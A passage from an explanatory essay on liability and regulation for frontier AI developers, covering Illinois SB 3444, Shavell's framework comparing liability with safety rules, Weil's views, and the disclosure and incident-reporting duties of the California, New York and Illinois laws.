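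Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026), citing Wired, reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) calls this a notable change because the company had mostly fought restrictive bills until then. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposed the shield, thought the bill was unlikely to pass. In remarks quoted in Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026), he cites the group's own poll, in which 90% of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is weak evidence of the exact figure, because it came from an opponent of the bill and few people have considered the question, but Wisor's forecast was right about the spring session. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent the bill back to the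 committee that assigns bills on 22 May, its latest deadline. It had gone no further by mid-June.

### When are safety rules better than liability?

In 1984, Shavell used four criteria to compare liability with safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt. Liability works better if companies know more than regulators about the danger and how to reduce it. It also costs less to run, since courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check everyone. Rules work better if companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

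A rule doesn't depend on W because the regulator can punish a missing safeguard while the company still has money. In the running example, the $150 billion developer needs to save $200 million for the safeguard to be worthwhile, but under strict liability it saves only $150 million. A fine of a little over $50 million for each year without the safeguard would make up the difference, if inspectors always noticed that it was missing. The developer could easily pay that fine, but it couldn't pay $1 trillion in damages after a catastrophe.

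Weil objects to regulation mainly because regulators understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it. Some rules would be too strict and others too lax, and a few might make systems more dangerous. Rules also do little to make companies look for new precautions. Where a rule would clearly be worthwhile, he thinks developers would follow the practice anyway if they expected to pay for the harm.

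The last step fails for a developer that can't pay the full damages. A rule requiring the $200 million safeguard would clearly be worthwhile, but the $150 billion developer doesn't buy it under strict liability. Weil would use punitive damages to correct this, but they raise the same problems of collection and justification as before. His point about unknown precautions is stronger, because a regulator can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented, and the most important safeguards for future AI systems may not exist yet.

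Shavell's answer was to use both regulation and liability. A regulator that can't tell how dangerous each company is has to set one standard for all of them. Liability can give the more dangerous companies a reason to do more than the standard requires, as long as they have enough money to lose. For this to work, companies that follow the rules must still be liable, since otherwise they would have no reason to exceed them. SB 3444 would have excused developers from liability if they followed the rules.

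Weil also accepts direct regulation in some areas. A developer might be liable for what thieves do with a stolen model but still be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers, and he thinks this may justify security rules combined with help from government experts. He also suggests some direct regulation of developers that publish their models for anyone to use.

### What do the state laws require?

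The new state laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing those risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

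Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, in the same two-year term as SB 3444. It would require large developers to assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary written before the governor had signed the bill, describes it as close to the California and New York laws, with the important addition that outside auditors would have to examine each large developer every year from 2028. No other state had required this.

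Audits could help with Ramakrishnan's worry that developers might avoid looking for dangers because the records could be used against them. A developer gains less by not looking if an outsider has to examine it anyway. Plaintiffs might also use a developer's published plan against it, since a company that broke its own safety rules would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

None of these laws gives victims more to collect. The Illinois bill, for example, doesn't let victims sue over a violation, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. The laws also give developers little incentive to take expensive precautions. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with the $50 million a year needed in the running example. Even a larger fine might not get the safeguard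 installed, because these laws let developers decide which safeguards to put in their plans.
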